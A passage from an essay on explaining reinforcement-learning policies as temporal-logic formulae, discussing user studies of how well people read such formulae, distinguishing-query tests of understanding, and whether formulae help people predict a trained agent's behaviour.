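It's also unclear how much translating the formulae helps. In the capture-the-flag experiment, Siu and colleagues presented formulae as symbols, indented English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy. They apparently had more trouble thinking through everything a formula permits than reading the symbols.

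### Prediction and trust

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a program for people who know what behaviour they want but can't write it in temporal logic. The program keeps a list of formulae that fit the user's answers, and asks about a run that satisfies some of them but not others. Similar questions could test whether somebody has understood a readout. For "¬knight U rook", the program could show a king that wanders over free squares for ever and ask whether this satisfies the formula. A reader who says yes has missed that "until" requires the king to reach the rook eventually.

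Passing such a test would show that a person understands the formula, but they may still be unable to predict the policy. The experiments on reading temporal logic involved no trained policy, and the players with flowcharts had to follow a rule themselves instead of predicting what an agent would do. A direct test would put a policy in a new environment and ask people where it will go, with some given the formula and others having only watched earlier runs. If the formula were unfaithful, as "F coin" would be for the CoinRun agent, understanding it could well make people's predictions worse.

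Readers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have understood a formula. In the capture-the-flag experiment, participants were only very slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The 13 who knew formal methods well were highly confident in both cases, with no significant difference.
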